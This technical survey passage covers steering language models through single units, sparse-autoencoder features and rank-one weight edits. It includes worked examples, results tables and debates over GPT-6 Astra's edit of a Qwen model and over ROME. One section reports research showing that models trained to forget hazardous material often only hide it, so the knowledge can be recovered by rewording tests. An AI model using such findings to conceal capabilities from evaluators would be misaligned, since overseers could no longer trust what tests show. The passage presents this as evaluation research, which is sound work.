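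Suppose a small model makes agreement mistakes on two prompts. With m = logit("are") − logit("is"), it scores −3 on "The pictures on the wall near the door" and 0 on "The labels on the bottle". The target is 1 for both, so the requested changes are 4 and 1. Three candidate units have these invented first-order effects:

| Prompt | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Requested change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
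| "The pictures on the wall near the door" | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| "The labels on the bottle" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unrelated: "3 + 4 =" | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

On the first two prompts, unit C at strength 1 would do exactly what the experimenter wants, but it would also disturb the arithmetic. Driver-OMP takes this into account through its score. With μ = 1 and λ = 0, the score is

score = (unit's column · missing change)² / (unit's column · unit's column)

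where the columns include the row for the unrelated prompt. Unit A scores 16, B scores 12.5 and C scores 8.8. Without that row, C would have won with 17.

Driver-OMP therefore chooses A and gives it a strength of 1, which meets the first request in full. A change of 1 is still missing on the second prompt. For this remainder, B scores 0.5 and C only 0.03, so Driver-OMP chooses B next. B also adds 1 on the first prompt, where A already produces the full requested change, so the recalculation lowers A's strength to 0.75. The predicted changes are then 0.75 × 4 + 1 = 4 on the first prompt and 1 on the second.

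If both write vectors have length one and belong to different layers, these strengths have an energy of 0.75² + 1² = 1.56. If the limit is 1, the best strengths are 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B, which give predicted changes of 3.8 and 0.6 and a χ of 0.11. A alone could not meet both requests at any limit, because it has no effect on the second prompt.

Unlike Driver-OMP, Coverage-Driver would choose unit C first, because its coverage score leaves out the unrelated prompts. C covers both requests and scores 2, compared with 1.25 for B and 1 for A. The method considers the unrelated prompts only when it calculates the strengths, and here they would reduce C's strength to about 0.5, so each request would be only half met. If C were excluded, Coverage-Driver would choose B and then A, the same pair as Driver-OMP. The order would matter if the experimenter allowed only one unit. Driver-OMP would use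 A and correct one prompt fully, while Coverage-Driver would use B at a strength of 2.5. That would move both prompts by 2.5, which is too little for the first and too much for the second.

The steps so far rely on predictions, so the last step is to push the units in the real model. Suppose m actually rises by 3.2 and 0.7. The error is √(0.8² + 0.3²) / √17, or about 0.21. In Zhang's formal procedure, an intervention passes only if this error, the measured change on unrelated prompts and the energy are all below limits set in advance. The experiments use a limit of 0.4 for the error.

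The final test is necessary because effects need not add up, even roughly. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one steering vector that steers for four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer well for one task but whose sum steers for an unrelated one. These vectors were trained to behave this way, so they don't show how often ordinary units would. But they do show that we can't assume in general that increasing a unit's strength will increase the same effect, or that steering with two units together will combine their separate effects.

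### How close the chosen pushes came

Zhang tried the selection methods on two tasks with a clear numerical target. In indirect object identification, GPT-2 small receives a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to" and should rank "Mary" above "John" as the next word. The other task gives Qwen3-4B multiple-choice questions from the exam benchmark MMLU. Each question has a copy in which the correct option has swapped places with a wrong one, and the aim is to reproduce the scores that the four answer letters had before the swap.

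The table shows the average error, where 0 means the model reached the target exactly and 1 is as bad as doing nothing. Each method could use up to eight candidates.

| Selection method | Choosing the name | MMLU humanities | MMLU science and maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver-OMP | 0.201 | 0.279 | 0.175 |
| Coverage-Driver | 0.294 | 0.152 | 0.061 |
| Highest individual scores | 0.240 | 0.333 | 0.221 |
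| Random choice | 0.747 | 1.209 | 1.167 |
| Greedy search in the real model | 0.151 | 0.073 | 0.020 |

The first three methods differ much less from each other than from a random choice, which on MMLU moved the outputs further from the target. Taking the highest-scoring candidates did better than Coverage-Driver on the name task and worse on MMLU. The MMLU figures come from only three runs, and Coverage-Driver's error on humanities varied between runs by as much as its average. The greedy search did best on all three tasks, but it has to run the model many more times. It could serve as a second stage after gradients have narrowed the list of candidates.

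Zhang also measured the error on the same prompts that the methods used to choose candidates and strengths, which favours the methods. The MMLU candidates were attention heads and whole layer modules rather than single units, so the experiments test the selection method more than what a neuron can do.

### Reversal, feedback and reuse

Hitting one target on one set of prompts is a weak form of control, so Zhang proposes six measures. Reachability is the error in the table above. Signed reversal tests whether the opposite push undoes the change, and dose response tests whether a stronger push moves the output further towards the target. Feedback controllability is the ability to hit several targets by adjusting the strength according to the remaining error. Off-target preservation measures changes on unrelated prompts, and held-out reuse measures success on new prompts.

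On most of these measures, the direction of the push affected the outcome more than the selection method did. Zhang compared two ways of setting this direction. A pair direction is the difference between a component's activations on the test prompt and on that prompt's partner. The method is trying to reproduce the partner's output, so pair directions contain information about the answer. Averaged directions come from the training prompts and stay the same for every test prompt. The table adds up the results of the three selection methods.

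| Test | Task | Pair directions | Averaged directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite push restores the old output | MMLU humanities | 21 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| | MMLU science and maths | 23 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| | Sentiment | 20 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Feedback reaches the target | MMLU humanities | 129 of 144 | 24 of 144 |
| | MMLU science and maths | 133 of 144 | 22 of 144 |

Reachability on new prompts followed the same pattern. On MMLU and the sentiment task, Coverage-Driver and the ranking by individual scores passed in all eight runs with pair directions and in none with averaged directions. The sentiment task measures whether GPT-2 small prefers positive or negative words.

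In the feedback test, a controller measures the average value of m over the test prompts, compares it with the target and adjusts one multiplier that scales all the strengths together. The units, their relative strengths and the directions stay fixed. On the name task this reached all 24 targets, though two were within the tolerance from the start. On MMLU with averaged directions, 18 of the 24 successes in humanities and 9 of the 22 in science and maths were already within the tolerance before any steering, so the controller was needed for only 6 and 13 of them, respectively.

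Part of the reason is that the sign of the effect was unreliable. In science and maths with averaged directions, each selection method had four runs in which a stronger push moved the output steadily towards the target and four in which it moved the output steadily away. In the runs that moved away, a controller that responds to a low value by pushing harder would move the output even further from the target.

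Averaged directions are the closer comparison for single-unit steering because, like a unit's write vector, they are the same for every prompt. An experimenter who has a partner prompt for each test case could often copy the desired output from it without steering.

Results on new MMLU questions show a similar divide. When Zhang kept the components that Driver-OMP had chosen and recalculated their strengths with the new questions' targets, the intervention recovered about 99 per cent of the wanted change. With the components, strengths and averaged directions frozen, it recovered about 2 per cent. The chosen components could still produce the wanted change on new questions, but the frozen intervention largely failed to transfer.

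Sentiment is a partial exception. Frozen interventions with up to eight components recovered about 94 per cent of the average change on new prompts. But errors on individual prompts were large, and the percentage recovered had a standard deviation of more than 50 percentage points across runs.

None of the MMLU or sentiment runs met the standard for unrelated prompts. Zhang measured the change on these prompts by KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and set a limit of 0.001. The average was 0.006 to 0.012 for sentiment and 0.11 to 0.58 for MMLU. However, the MMLU runs used neither the penalty on unrelated prompts nor the energy limit, so their figures don't show whether the full method would have prevented the damage.

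### Leaving out the harmful dimensions

Many steering methods push a whole block of activations, such as the output of an attention head or an MLP, along one vector, so the experimenter can't adjust the individual numbers in the block separately. Suppose a push changes three of these numbers by equal amounts, with effects on m of +0.6, 0 and −0.4, for a total of +0.2. Making only the first change would have three times the effect with a third of the energy.

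*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this on Llama 2 7B with BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. It focuses on one attention head in layer 27, whose output has 128 dimensions. Each dimension multiplies its own column of a weight matrix, and that column acts like a write vector.

| Intervention | Accuracy on BoolQ |
|---|---|
| None | 70.52% |
| ITI, a method that steers attention heads | 71.56% |
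| SADI, a method that steers the whole head | 73.70% |
| Dimension 84 of the head alone | 74.53% |

Some other dimensions lowered the accuracy when pushed alone. Pushing four helpful dimensions together gave higher accuracy than pushing dimension 84 alone, and adding two harmful ones lowered it. Feng and colleagues found the same pattern in the output of an MLP in layer 20.

Dimension 84 was the best of 32 that the team tried in this head, so part of its lead of 0.8 points over SADI may be luck. The team explains the differences between dimensions by suggesting that each favours its own set of tokens. On a question whose answer is "yes", pushing dimension 84 raised "yes" and lowered "no", while pushing dimensions 44 and 100 raised irrelevant or wrong tokens. This explains how a dimension can help on such a question, but not whether dimension 84 makes the model better at the task, because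 any push towards "yes" would raise the accuracy of a model that says "no" too often.

Testing every dimension takes too long, so the AUSteer method chooses them by counting. It takes pairs of examples, one with a good response and one with a bad response, and records each dimension's activation on both. A dimension scores 0.9 if its activation is higher for the good response in 90 of 100 pairs, and 0.8 if it is lower in 80 of 100. The score depends on how often the activation differs in one direction, not on how much, so it can be compared between layers with very different activation sizes.

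AUSteer then scales the highest-scoring activations instead of adding a constant. With an overall strength α, the two activations in the example change to

new activation = (1 + 0.9α) × old activation

new activation = (1 − 0.8α) × old activation

A more consistent activation thus gets a stronger push, and the push also scales with the activation's current value. At α = 1, the first activation goes from 0.5 to 0.95 and the second from 0.5 to 0.1.

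The rule can push in the wrong direction when an activation is negative. Suppose a unit's activation is usually −0.2 for good responses and −0.5 for bad ones. Because it is higher for good responses, the rule multiplies it by more than one. A factor of 1.9 turns −0.3 into −0.57, which is typical of a bad response. Attention outputs and gated neurons both take negative values, so this could be common.

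Even so, AUSteer beat the whole-block methods that Feng and colleagues tested against it, on several models and on tasks including commonsense reasoning, mathematics and open-ended writing. It changed at most 100 activations, while the other methods changed hundreds or thousands. This is good evidence that much of a typical steering vector is unnecessary, but weaker evidence for the counting rule, since a different way of choosing 100 activations might work as well.

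### When the highest scores are not the best choice

AUSteer and most methods for choosing sparse-autoencoder features rely on scores computed from recorded activations. Guo and colleagues proved that such scores can't guarantee an effect, but they could still rank the most useful features highest. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) tested whether they do, using Gemma-2-2B and Llama 2 7B. They tested four scores, based on: the difference in a feature's average activation between good and bad examples, the difference in how often it fires, a combination of the two, and the statistical dependence between the feature and the behaviour. The tasks were to change a text's sentiment, make text less toxic, and control the answer when the prompt contradicts what the model has learned.

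Each method adds the write vectors of the k highest-scoring features. As the team raised k from 100 to 1,500, success rose quickly at first, then levelled off or fell. In a second test, they set k to 100, kept the top 50 features and drew the other 50 at random from the next 100 in the ranking. They did this 32 times, and some of these sets beat the top 100.

With 32 sets tried, we should expect a few to beat the top 100 even if the ranking is slightly informative. The experiment shows that the order from rank 51 to rank 150 matters little, and that the top 100 is not the best possible set. It doesn't show that the scores are useless, since every set included the top 50.

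The team proposes feature splitting as the explanation. A sparse autoencoder often divides one concept among several features with similar write vectors. One may fire on most of the good examples and another on only a few, so their scores differ greatly. But a feature's first-order effect depends on its write vector, not on how often it fires, so two features with nearly the same write vector will have nearly the same effect when pushed equally.

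The team's remedy, NIFS, works down the ranking from the top and adds each feature along with its nearest neighbours, the features whose write vectors point in the most similar directions. It looks for neighbours only among features with reasonably high scores and stops when the set contains k features. A neighbour with a cosine similarity of 0.7 to its closest core feature gets 0.7 times its usual strength.

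NIFS improved the average success rate in all 24 combinations of model, task and score. The gains were mostly small, averaging 1.4 percentage points. The largest was on Llama, where success at making text less toxic rose from 80.8 to 85.3 per cent. Fluency hardly changed. Some of the gain could come from stronger steering, because adding several nearly parallel vectors produces a longer vector in their shared direction. Driver-OMP would instead skip most of these neighbours, since a feature with the same effects as one already chosen adds little to the fit.

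The alternative is to also consider the unit's output when choosing it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, did this for MLP neurons in open models. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose each neuron using the passages that make it fire most, an automated description and its J-lens readout, without labelled examples.

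Steering with these neurons' write vectors changed the models' behaviour about as well as trained methods did. The neurons usually recognised harmful text less accurately than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though more accurately than a search for keywords or similar passages.

Their steering result is more favourable to single units than Wu and colleagues' AxBench scores, possibly because the J-lens readouts made it easier to choose neurons by their output. Matching trained vectors is still a modest standard for a steering method, since prompting did much better in AxBench.

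### When one unit is enough

The strongest result for a single unit comes from a version of Qwen2.5-3B that reinforcement learning had recently taught to call external tools, such as a search function, in a fixed format. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) compared this model with the original by training a crosscoder on both. A crosscoder is a learned dictionary like a sparse autoencoder, except that each feature has one write vector for each model. In this crosscoder, a tenth of the features could write only to the tool-using model and another tenth only to the original.

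The team looked for features that belonged only to the tool-using model and were active far more often on tool-use text than on ordinary text. Seven features at layer 13 qualified. They then multiplied the chosen features' contributions to the residual stream by various factors and counted how often the model called a tool listed in the prompt.

| Features pushed | Number | Gain in correct tool calls | 95% interval |
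|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-using model's own features | 1 | 65.0 points | 47.9 to 82.1 |
| Shared features | 5 | 47.5 points | 27.0 to 68.0 |
| Ordinary crosscoder | 2 | 57.5 points | 41.5 to 73.5 |
| Ordinary crosscoder | 33 | 70.0 points | 53.5 to 86.5 |

Multiplying one feature by 32 raised the share of correct tool calls by 65 percentage points, and using all seven did no better. Combining the seven with shared features raised it by only 35 points. Shportko and colleagues suggest that the write vectors interfered with each other, much as one would expect from the pairwise terms in the second-order expansion.

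The test used 40 prompts, so a gain of 65 points is 26 more correct calls, and the interval is wide. Each row shows the best of several combinations of strength and number of features, so all the gains look somewhat larger than they would on new prompts. At other layers the best result averaged 43 points, and two layers had no suitable feature.

Shportko and colleagues emphasise that an ordinary crosscoder, which reserves no features for either model, needed 33 features to reach its peak. But it had already gained 57.5 points with two, and the intervals overlap so much that two ordinary features may steer as well as one reserved feature. Reserving features made the single unit easier to find but did not make steering more effective overall.

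It also helps that the model already had the skill and that the skill was easy to bring out. Before any steering, the tool-using model called a correct tool on 19 per cent of a larger set of prompts. Just replacing its activations with the crosscoders' reconstructions raised this to 50 per cent on average. The features that best distinguished tool-use text detected the template of a tool call rather than a general idea of using tools. Pushing such a feature probably makes the model begin a call in the format it has learned, which it can then complete with a tool's name from the list in the prompt.

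## Turning a push into a permanent change of the weights

In the tool-use experiment, the model called tools more often only while the software was multiplying a feature's contribution. To make a change last, an experimenter can write it into the weights, so that anyone who loads the model gets the new behaviour without running extra code. For several of the pushes described so far, a short calculation gives a weight change with exactly the same effect.

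### Pushes with an exact equivalent

Let W be the down-projection matrix of an MLP, whose columns are the neurons' write vectors, and let a be the list of the neurons' activations. The MLP's output is

Wa + b

where b is a constant vector called the bias. Adding α to the activation of a neuron with write vector v adds αv to this output on every token, and so does replacing b with b + αv. In a model without a bias, the experimenter has to add one.

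Scaling needs no bias. Neuron i contributes the product aᵢvᵢ, so multiplying its column of W by s has the same effect as multiplying its activation by s. The other interventions combine these two changes:

| Intervention on one neuron | Equivalent change to the weights |
|---|---|
| Adding α | Add αv to the bias |
| Scaling by s | Multiply the neuron's column by s |
| Zero ablation | Set the column to zero |
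| Setting to c | Set the column to zero and add cv to the bias |
| Mean ablation | Set the column to zero and add āv to the bias |

These equivalences hold only for pushes at every token position, because the same weights process every token. A push at only the last prompt token therefore has no counterpart in the table. A constant push on a sparse-autoencoder feature can also become a bias, but scaling a feature has no exact equivalent weight change, because the feature's activation comes from an encoder that is not part of the model.

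### Rank-one edits

A bias pushes equally hard on every text, and scaling a column can only strengthen, weaken or reverse what a neuron already writes. A rank-one edit is more flexible. It adds to W a matrix vuᵀ whose columns are all multiples of one vector v: the first column is u₁v, the second is u₂v, and so on. Here v can be any direction in the stream, and u contains one number for each neuron. Multiplying out gives

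(W + vuᵀ)a = Wa + (u·a)v

The edited model therefore behaves like the original with a push along v. The strength of the push is u·a, so it depends on how active the neurons are on the current token.

In an invented example, an MLP has two neurons and the stream has two entries. The write vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 2). Neuron 1 is active after plural subjects, and adding v = (1, −1) to the stream makes "are" more likely relative to "is". With u = (0.5, 0), the edit adds 0.5v to the first write vector, which becomes (1.5, −0.5), and leaves the second unchanged. The table compares this edit with a bias of 2v.

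| Text | Activations | Original output | Output with the edit | Output with the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The keys" | (4, 1) | (4, 2) | (6, 0) | (6, 0) |
| "The key" | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (2, 0) |
| A text where neuron 1 is negative | (−4, 1) | (−4, 2) | (−6, 4) | (−2, 0) |

After "The keys", u·a is 2, so the edit and the bias have the same effect. After "The key", the edit has no effect, but the bias still pushes towards "are". On the third text, the edit pushes towards "is", because the strength of the push changes sign with the neuron's activation. The strength also has no upper limit, so the push becomes unusually strong when the neuron is unusually active.

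### GPT-6 Astra's edit of a small Qwen model

An edit of this form attracted wide attention in November 2026. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, better at mathematics without using gradients. Astra could run Python code on the weights and try the model on up to 50 batches of text or practice problems. Astra found that Qwen often repeats itself until it runs out of tokens. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 93 per cent of Qwen's answers reached the 32,768-token limit.

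Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains the edit step by step. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each consisting of a piece of useful reasoning and a version of it that loops. From these it computed a difference-in-means vector that points from useful reasoning towards looping, and scaled it to length one. If d is this direction, a column w of the down-projection writes an amount d·w along it. Astra replaced selected columns with

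w − 6(d·w)d

Subtracting this component once would remove it, but subtracting it six times reverses it, so a column that used to add 1 along d now adds −5. Astra changed 64 columns in layer 15 and 64 in layer 19, choosing the neurons that added most along d on looping text. These columns contain 131,072 weights, or 0.016 per cent of the model.

Astra found these settings by trial and error. On practice problems, the unedited model's accuracy was about 9 per cent. Removing the component from every column in both layers raised it to 33 per cent, and the final edit raised it to 55 per cent. Using a random direction gave 12.5 per cent, so the choice of direction mattered. Smaller differences between the trials may be due to chance, because Astra tested each edit on a fresh batch of problems.

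The final scores, in per cent, also cover GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and IFEval, a test of following instructions:

| Qwen3.5-0.8B | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval | MATH-500 answers that hit the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 7.9 | 13.8 | 21.0 | 93.0 |
| After the edit | 48.1 | 67.1 | 62.3 | 33.1 |

The gain came from stopping the loops. When Astra had only 10 or 25 batches, more than 86 per cent of the answers still hit the limit, and the MATH-500 score reached only 12.3 and 14.1 respectively. On Gemma 3 270M, another small model, which rarely loops, Astra's best edit raised the score from 6.8 to 7.7. Takehi and colleagues conclude that the edit lets the model finish answers that it could already work out. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) adds that Takehi and colleagues ran Astra once per budget, so it is unknown how much the results would vary between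 runs.

Takehi and colleagues nevertheless see the edit as an example of Astra reasoning about what each part of a network computes and changing the weights accordingly. They expect language models to take over work that training algorithms now do. Their other experiments support this on a small scale. In one, Astra was given the weights of a controller that had never got a simulated car over a jump. It changed 3.5 per cent of them without using any tools, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs.

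Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects that these are different techniques. Astra worked directly from raw weights only on networks with at most 172,000 weights. For Qwen, it wrote programs and ran the model, as a human engineer would. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, likewise argues that a capable human researcher could have done all of it.

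### The edit as steering

Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, describe the Qwen edit as activation steering with a strength that depends on the context. This follows from the rank-one formula. In each edited layer, v is the loop direction d, and u has the entry −6(d·w) for each selected neuron and zero for all others. The strength of the push on any token is then

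u·a = −6 × (the amount that the selected neurons write along d)

If these neurons would have added 0.5 along the loop direction, the edit adds −3, for a total of −2.5. The push against looping is therefore strongest when the selected neurons contribute most to looping, and it is close to zero on text where they contribute little.

Any rank-one edit of a down-projection can be rewritten this way, so the algebra alone does not show whether Astra did anything new. The method Astra used to find its direction is better evidence, and steering researchers have used the same method for years.

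Treating the edit as steering also suggested a way to make it more effective. Wang and colleagues kept the direction d and trained u, which they call the sensing vector, instead of calculating it from the existing columns, and this improved the edit. They also found that Astra's short invented texts gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's real answers did.

Barry chose u by a different method. He labelled tokens from the model's own answers as looping or productive, and looked for the u with the smallest total size, Σ|uⱼ|, that satisfies

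u·a ≤ −δ on looping tokens

|u·a| ≤ ε on productive tokens

The first condition requires a push of at least δ away from looping, and the second allows almost no push elsewhere. Both conditions are linear in u, so standard software can solve for u efficiently as a linear program. No u meets every condition, so the program penalises violations instead of forbidding them. Minimising the total size of the entries sets most of them to zero, which also determines which neurons to change. Barry kept eight neurons per layer.

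| Edit | Weights changed | GSM8K | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 14.1 | 7.0 | 22.9 |
| Astra's | 130,188 | 68.2 | 50.9 | 61.9 |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 16,291 | 69.6 | 51.7 | 59.7 |
| Linear program, direction from Qwen's answers | 16,271 | 65.4 | 47.8 | 60.4 |

So sixteen neurons did about as well as Astra's 128. The direction from Qwen's own answers did worse on the mathematics tests, which agrees with Wang and colleagues, though the gap is small. All three edits use the two layers that Astra chose, so the comparison doesn't show whether other layers would have worked as well.

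### The cost of a push that never stops

The size of the improvement depends heavily on whether Qwen3.5-0.8B's thinking mode is on. In this mode, the model writes out long reasoning before it answers. Its makers leave the mode off by default and warn that it makes the model prone to loops. Takehi and colleagues turned it on for their tests. According to Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026), an independent user reproduced their low starting score, then turned thinking off and kept the same token limit. The unedited model then scored between 44 and 52 per cent on MATH-500, depending on how the answers are counted, which is about as good as the edited model with thinking on.

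In a separate replication, Jonathan Coletti ran the edited model with thinking off. It scored 2.2 points lower on MATH-500 than the unedited model in the same mode (95 per cent confidence interval 0.1 to 4.3), and slightly lower on GSM8K and IFEval.

Takehi and colleagues reply that they tested a reasonable setting in which the model loops, and that switching off thinking raises the score without fixing the weights. Both points are fair, but Coletti's result shows a disadvantage of editing. The edited weights keep pushing against looping even when thinking is off and there is no looping to correct, whereas a user who steers can stop.

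### Whether locating a fact shows where to edit it

Astra looked for the neurons that wrote most along the loop direction and edited those. Researchers had earlier taken the same approach to changing a model's factual knowledge, looking for where the model stores a fact and intervening there. In 2022, Dai and colleagues searched for knowledge neurons, individual neurons that control the expression of a particular fact. To check their choices, they adjusted the neurons' activations, and the model expressed the fact more or less strongly.

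Meng and colleagues introduced a method for editing the weights in the same year. ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, applies a rank-one edit to the down-projection of a single layer. Suppose k is the list of activations that this matrix receives when the model reads "Space Needle", and y is an output that would lead the later layers to place the tower in Rome instead of Seattle. If u·k = 1 and v = y − Wk, then

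(W + vuᵀ)k = Wk + (y − Wk) = y

Many vectors u satisfy u·k = 1. ROME uses statistics from a larger collection of text to find one that responds weakly to other subjects, so that the edit affects them as little as possible.

To decide which layer to edit, Meng and colleagues relied on causal tracing. The experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which makes the model lose the fact, then restores the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the fact returns:

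tracing effect = (p restored − p noised) / (p original − p noised)

Here p is the probability of the correct answer. In one example, noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring some layers raised it to 0.462, the tracing effect would be 0.5. Averaged over many facts, the effect was largest in the early to middle layers. ROME edits layer 6 by default in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

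Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing predicts editing success for individual facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and used ROME to replace each with a false one, in nine different layers. They measured success as the rise in the false answer's probability divided by the largest possible rise. For instance, an edit that raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.80 scores 0.79/0.99, or about 0.80.

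At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse for facts that tracing located there. In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent. Edits to the layers that editing methods usually change worked even though many facts appeared to be stored well outside those layers.

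This result is partly due to how well ROME works. Its average success was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent in every layer except the last. That leaves little variation for tracing to predict, and much of the variation that the choice of layer explains is probably due to edits working poorly in the last layer. But Hase and colleagues found the same lack of a relationship with other editing methods, measures of success, models and datasets.

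They then tried four variants of the editing task, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Tracing results were related to editing success in only one variant, which resembled tracing because the edit had to make the model give the correct answer despite noise on the subject. Even in that variant, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

A likely explanation is that the residual stream is additive. An edit can override a fact by adding a vector that outweighs the contribution of the weights that store it, and it can do this from many layers without changing those weights. The result of Hase and colleagues mostly concerns whole layers, so it leaves open whether knowing the exact neurons would help more.

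Later work makes it less likely that a fact has a single neuron to edit. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. ROME avoids this difficulty because its u generally has a nonzero entry for every neuron, so the edit alters every column of the matrix a little.

### Hidden and removed knowledge

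If an edit can override a fact without touching the weights that store it, a changed answer is weak evidence that the fact is gone. This matters for unlearning, which is further training intended to make a model forget something. Shone and Dunlap examined publicly released models that had been trained to forget hazardous material. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

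In the usual test, the model picks the letter of the correct answer. An alternative is to compare the probabilities the model gives to the full text of each answer. *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before the unlearning.

Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) reports a similar gap in a separate controlled study. Models that had apparently forgotten information on standard tests gave different results when researchers reworded the questions and varied the prompts. A low score on one test therefore shows only that the model no longer gives the answer in that format. To claim that an edit has deleted something, an experimenter has to test for it in several other formats.

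## Whether a single neuron has a single role

Pushing or editing a neuron changes everything the neuron does. Astra chose 128 of Qwen's neurons to edit because of what they wrote along the loop direction. If some of them also helped the model choose French word endings, the edit may have damaged its French. The risk of such side effects depends on how many unrelated roles a typical neuron has, which researchers argued about intensely in the autumn of 2026.

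Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Early evidence from language models was similar. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, Geva and colleagues found an average of 3.6 recognisable patterns per neuron in a small model.

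### Storing more concepts than dimensions

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, write the activation vector as a sum:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

Here fᵢ is the value of concept i on the current text, and wᵢ is the direction that represents that concept. A space with m dimensions has at most m directions at right angles to each other. If there are more than m concepts, some of their directions must overlap.

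Suppose a layer has only two neurons but represents three concepts, in directions 120° apart:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plural | 1 | 0 |
| French | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Colour | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To read a concept back, one takes the dot product of h with the concept's direction and replaces a negative result with zero. If only "French" is present, with a value of 1, the dot products are 1 for French, −0.5 for plural and −0.5 for colour, so all three concepts are read back exactly. If the text is both French and plural, h is (0.5, 0.87), and both concepts are read back as 0.5 instead of 1. This error is called interference.

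Suppose the text is only about colour, and an experimenter raises neuron 2 by 1 to promote French. The readout for French rises from 0 to about 0.4, and the readout for colour falls from 1 to about 0.1. Because neuron 2 takes part in both concepts, any change to it alone changes both readouts.

Interference is much milder in a space with thousands of dimensions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. The number of directions that fit within a fixed limit on overlap grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the space can hold far more than 4,096 concepts. But interference accumulates with each concept present. It typically totals about √100 × 0.016 = 0.16 when 100 other concepts are present, and about 1, as large as the value being read, when 4,096 are. The scheme therefore works only if each text involves a small share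 of the concepts.

It also relies on a nonlinear readout. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two concepts share a single dimension. As the concepts become rarer, replacing negative values with zero recovers both almost perfectly, while any linear readout misses at least half of each concept's variance.

Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. Suppose two neurons represent two concepts along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The directions are at right angles, so the concepts don't interfere, but both neurons respond to both concepts. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. They add that dictionary methods can find interpretable features even without superposition, so the success of those methods doesn't prove it either. With or without superposition, pushing one such neuron changes both concepts.

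### Learned features and their own problems

If neurons mix concepts, the obvious remedy is to find each concept's own direction and steer along it. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to turn the 512 neurons of a one-layer model into more than 4,000 features. A human judge, not told which were which, found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) recounts that the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the judge could not form any hypothesis about it. Also in 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of neurons, even by its most generous measure. Much of the field then moved from neurons to features.

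Features have their own problems, beginning with reconstruction error. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated how much a model's predictions worsen when a single autoencoder's output replaces the residual stream at one layer. Even with the best autoencoders of the time, the model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Neel Nanda agreed with the general point but replied that it is hard to convert prediction quality into training compute accurately. Anything the autoencoder fails to reconstruct is also missing from the features available for steering.

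Feature splitting, which divides one concept among several features, makes it harder to know which feature to push. Absorption is less visible and results from the penalty that keeps most features at zero. Suppose p and q are perpendicular unit vectors, where p is the direction for plural nouns and q is the direction for the word "keys". On "keys", the stream contains p + q. An autoencoder with one feature for each direction needs two activations of 1, at a penalty of 2λ. A single feature with the write vector (p + q)/√2 can reproduce p + q with one activation of 1.41, at a penalty of 1.41λ.

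Training therefore favours a "keys" feature that includes the plural direction, and a plural feature that is active on most plural nouns but inactive on "keys". Ablating the plural feature after "The keys" would have no effect, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent the noun's number there. Strengthening the "keys" feature would also push the model towards plural verbs.

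High scores on the usual tests don't rule out such problems. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations.

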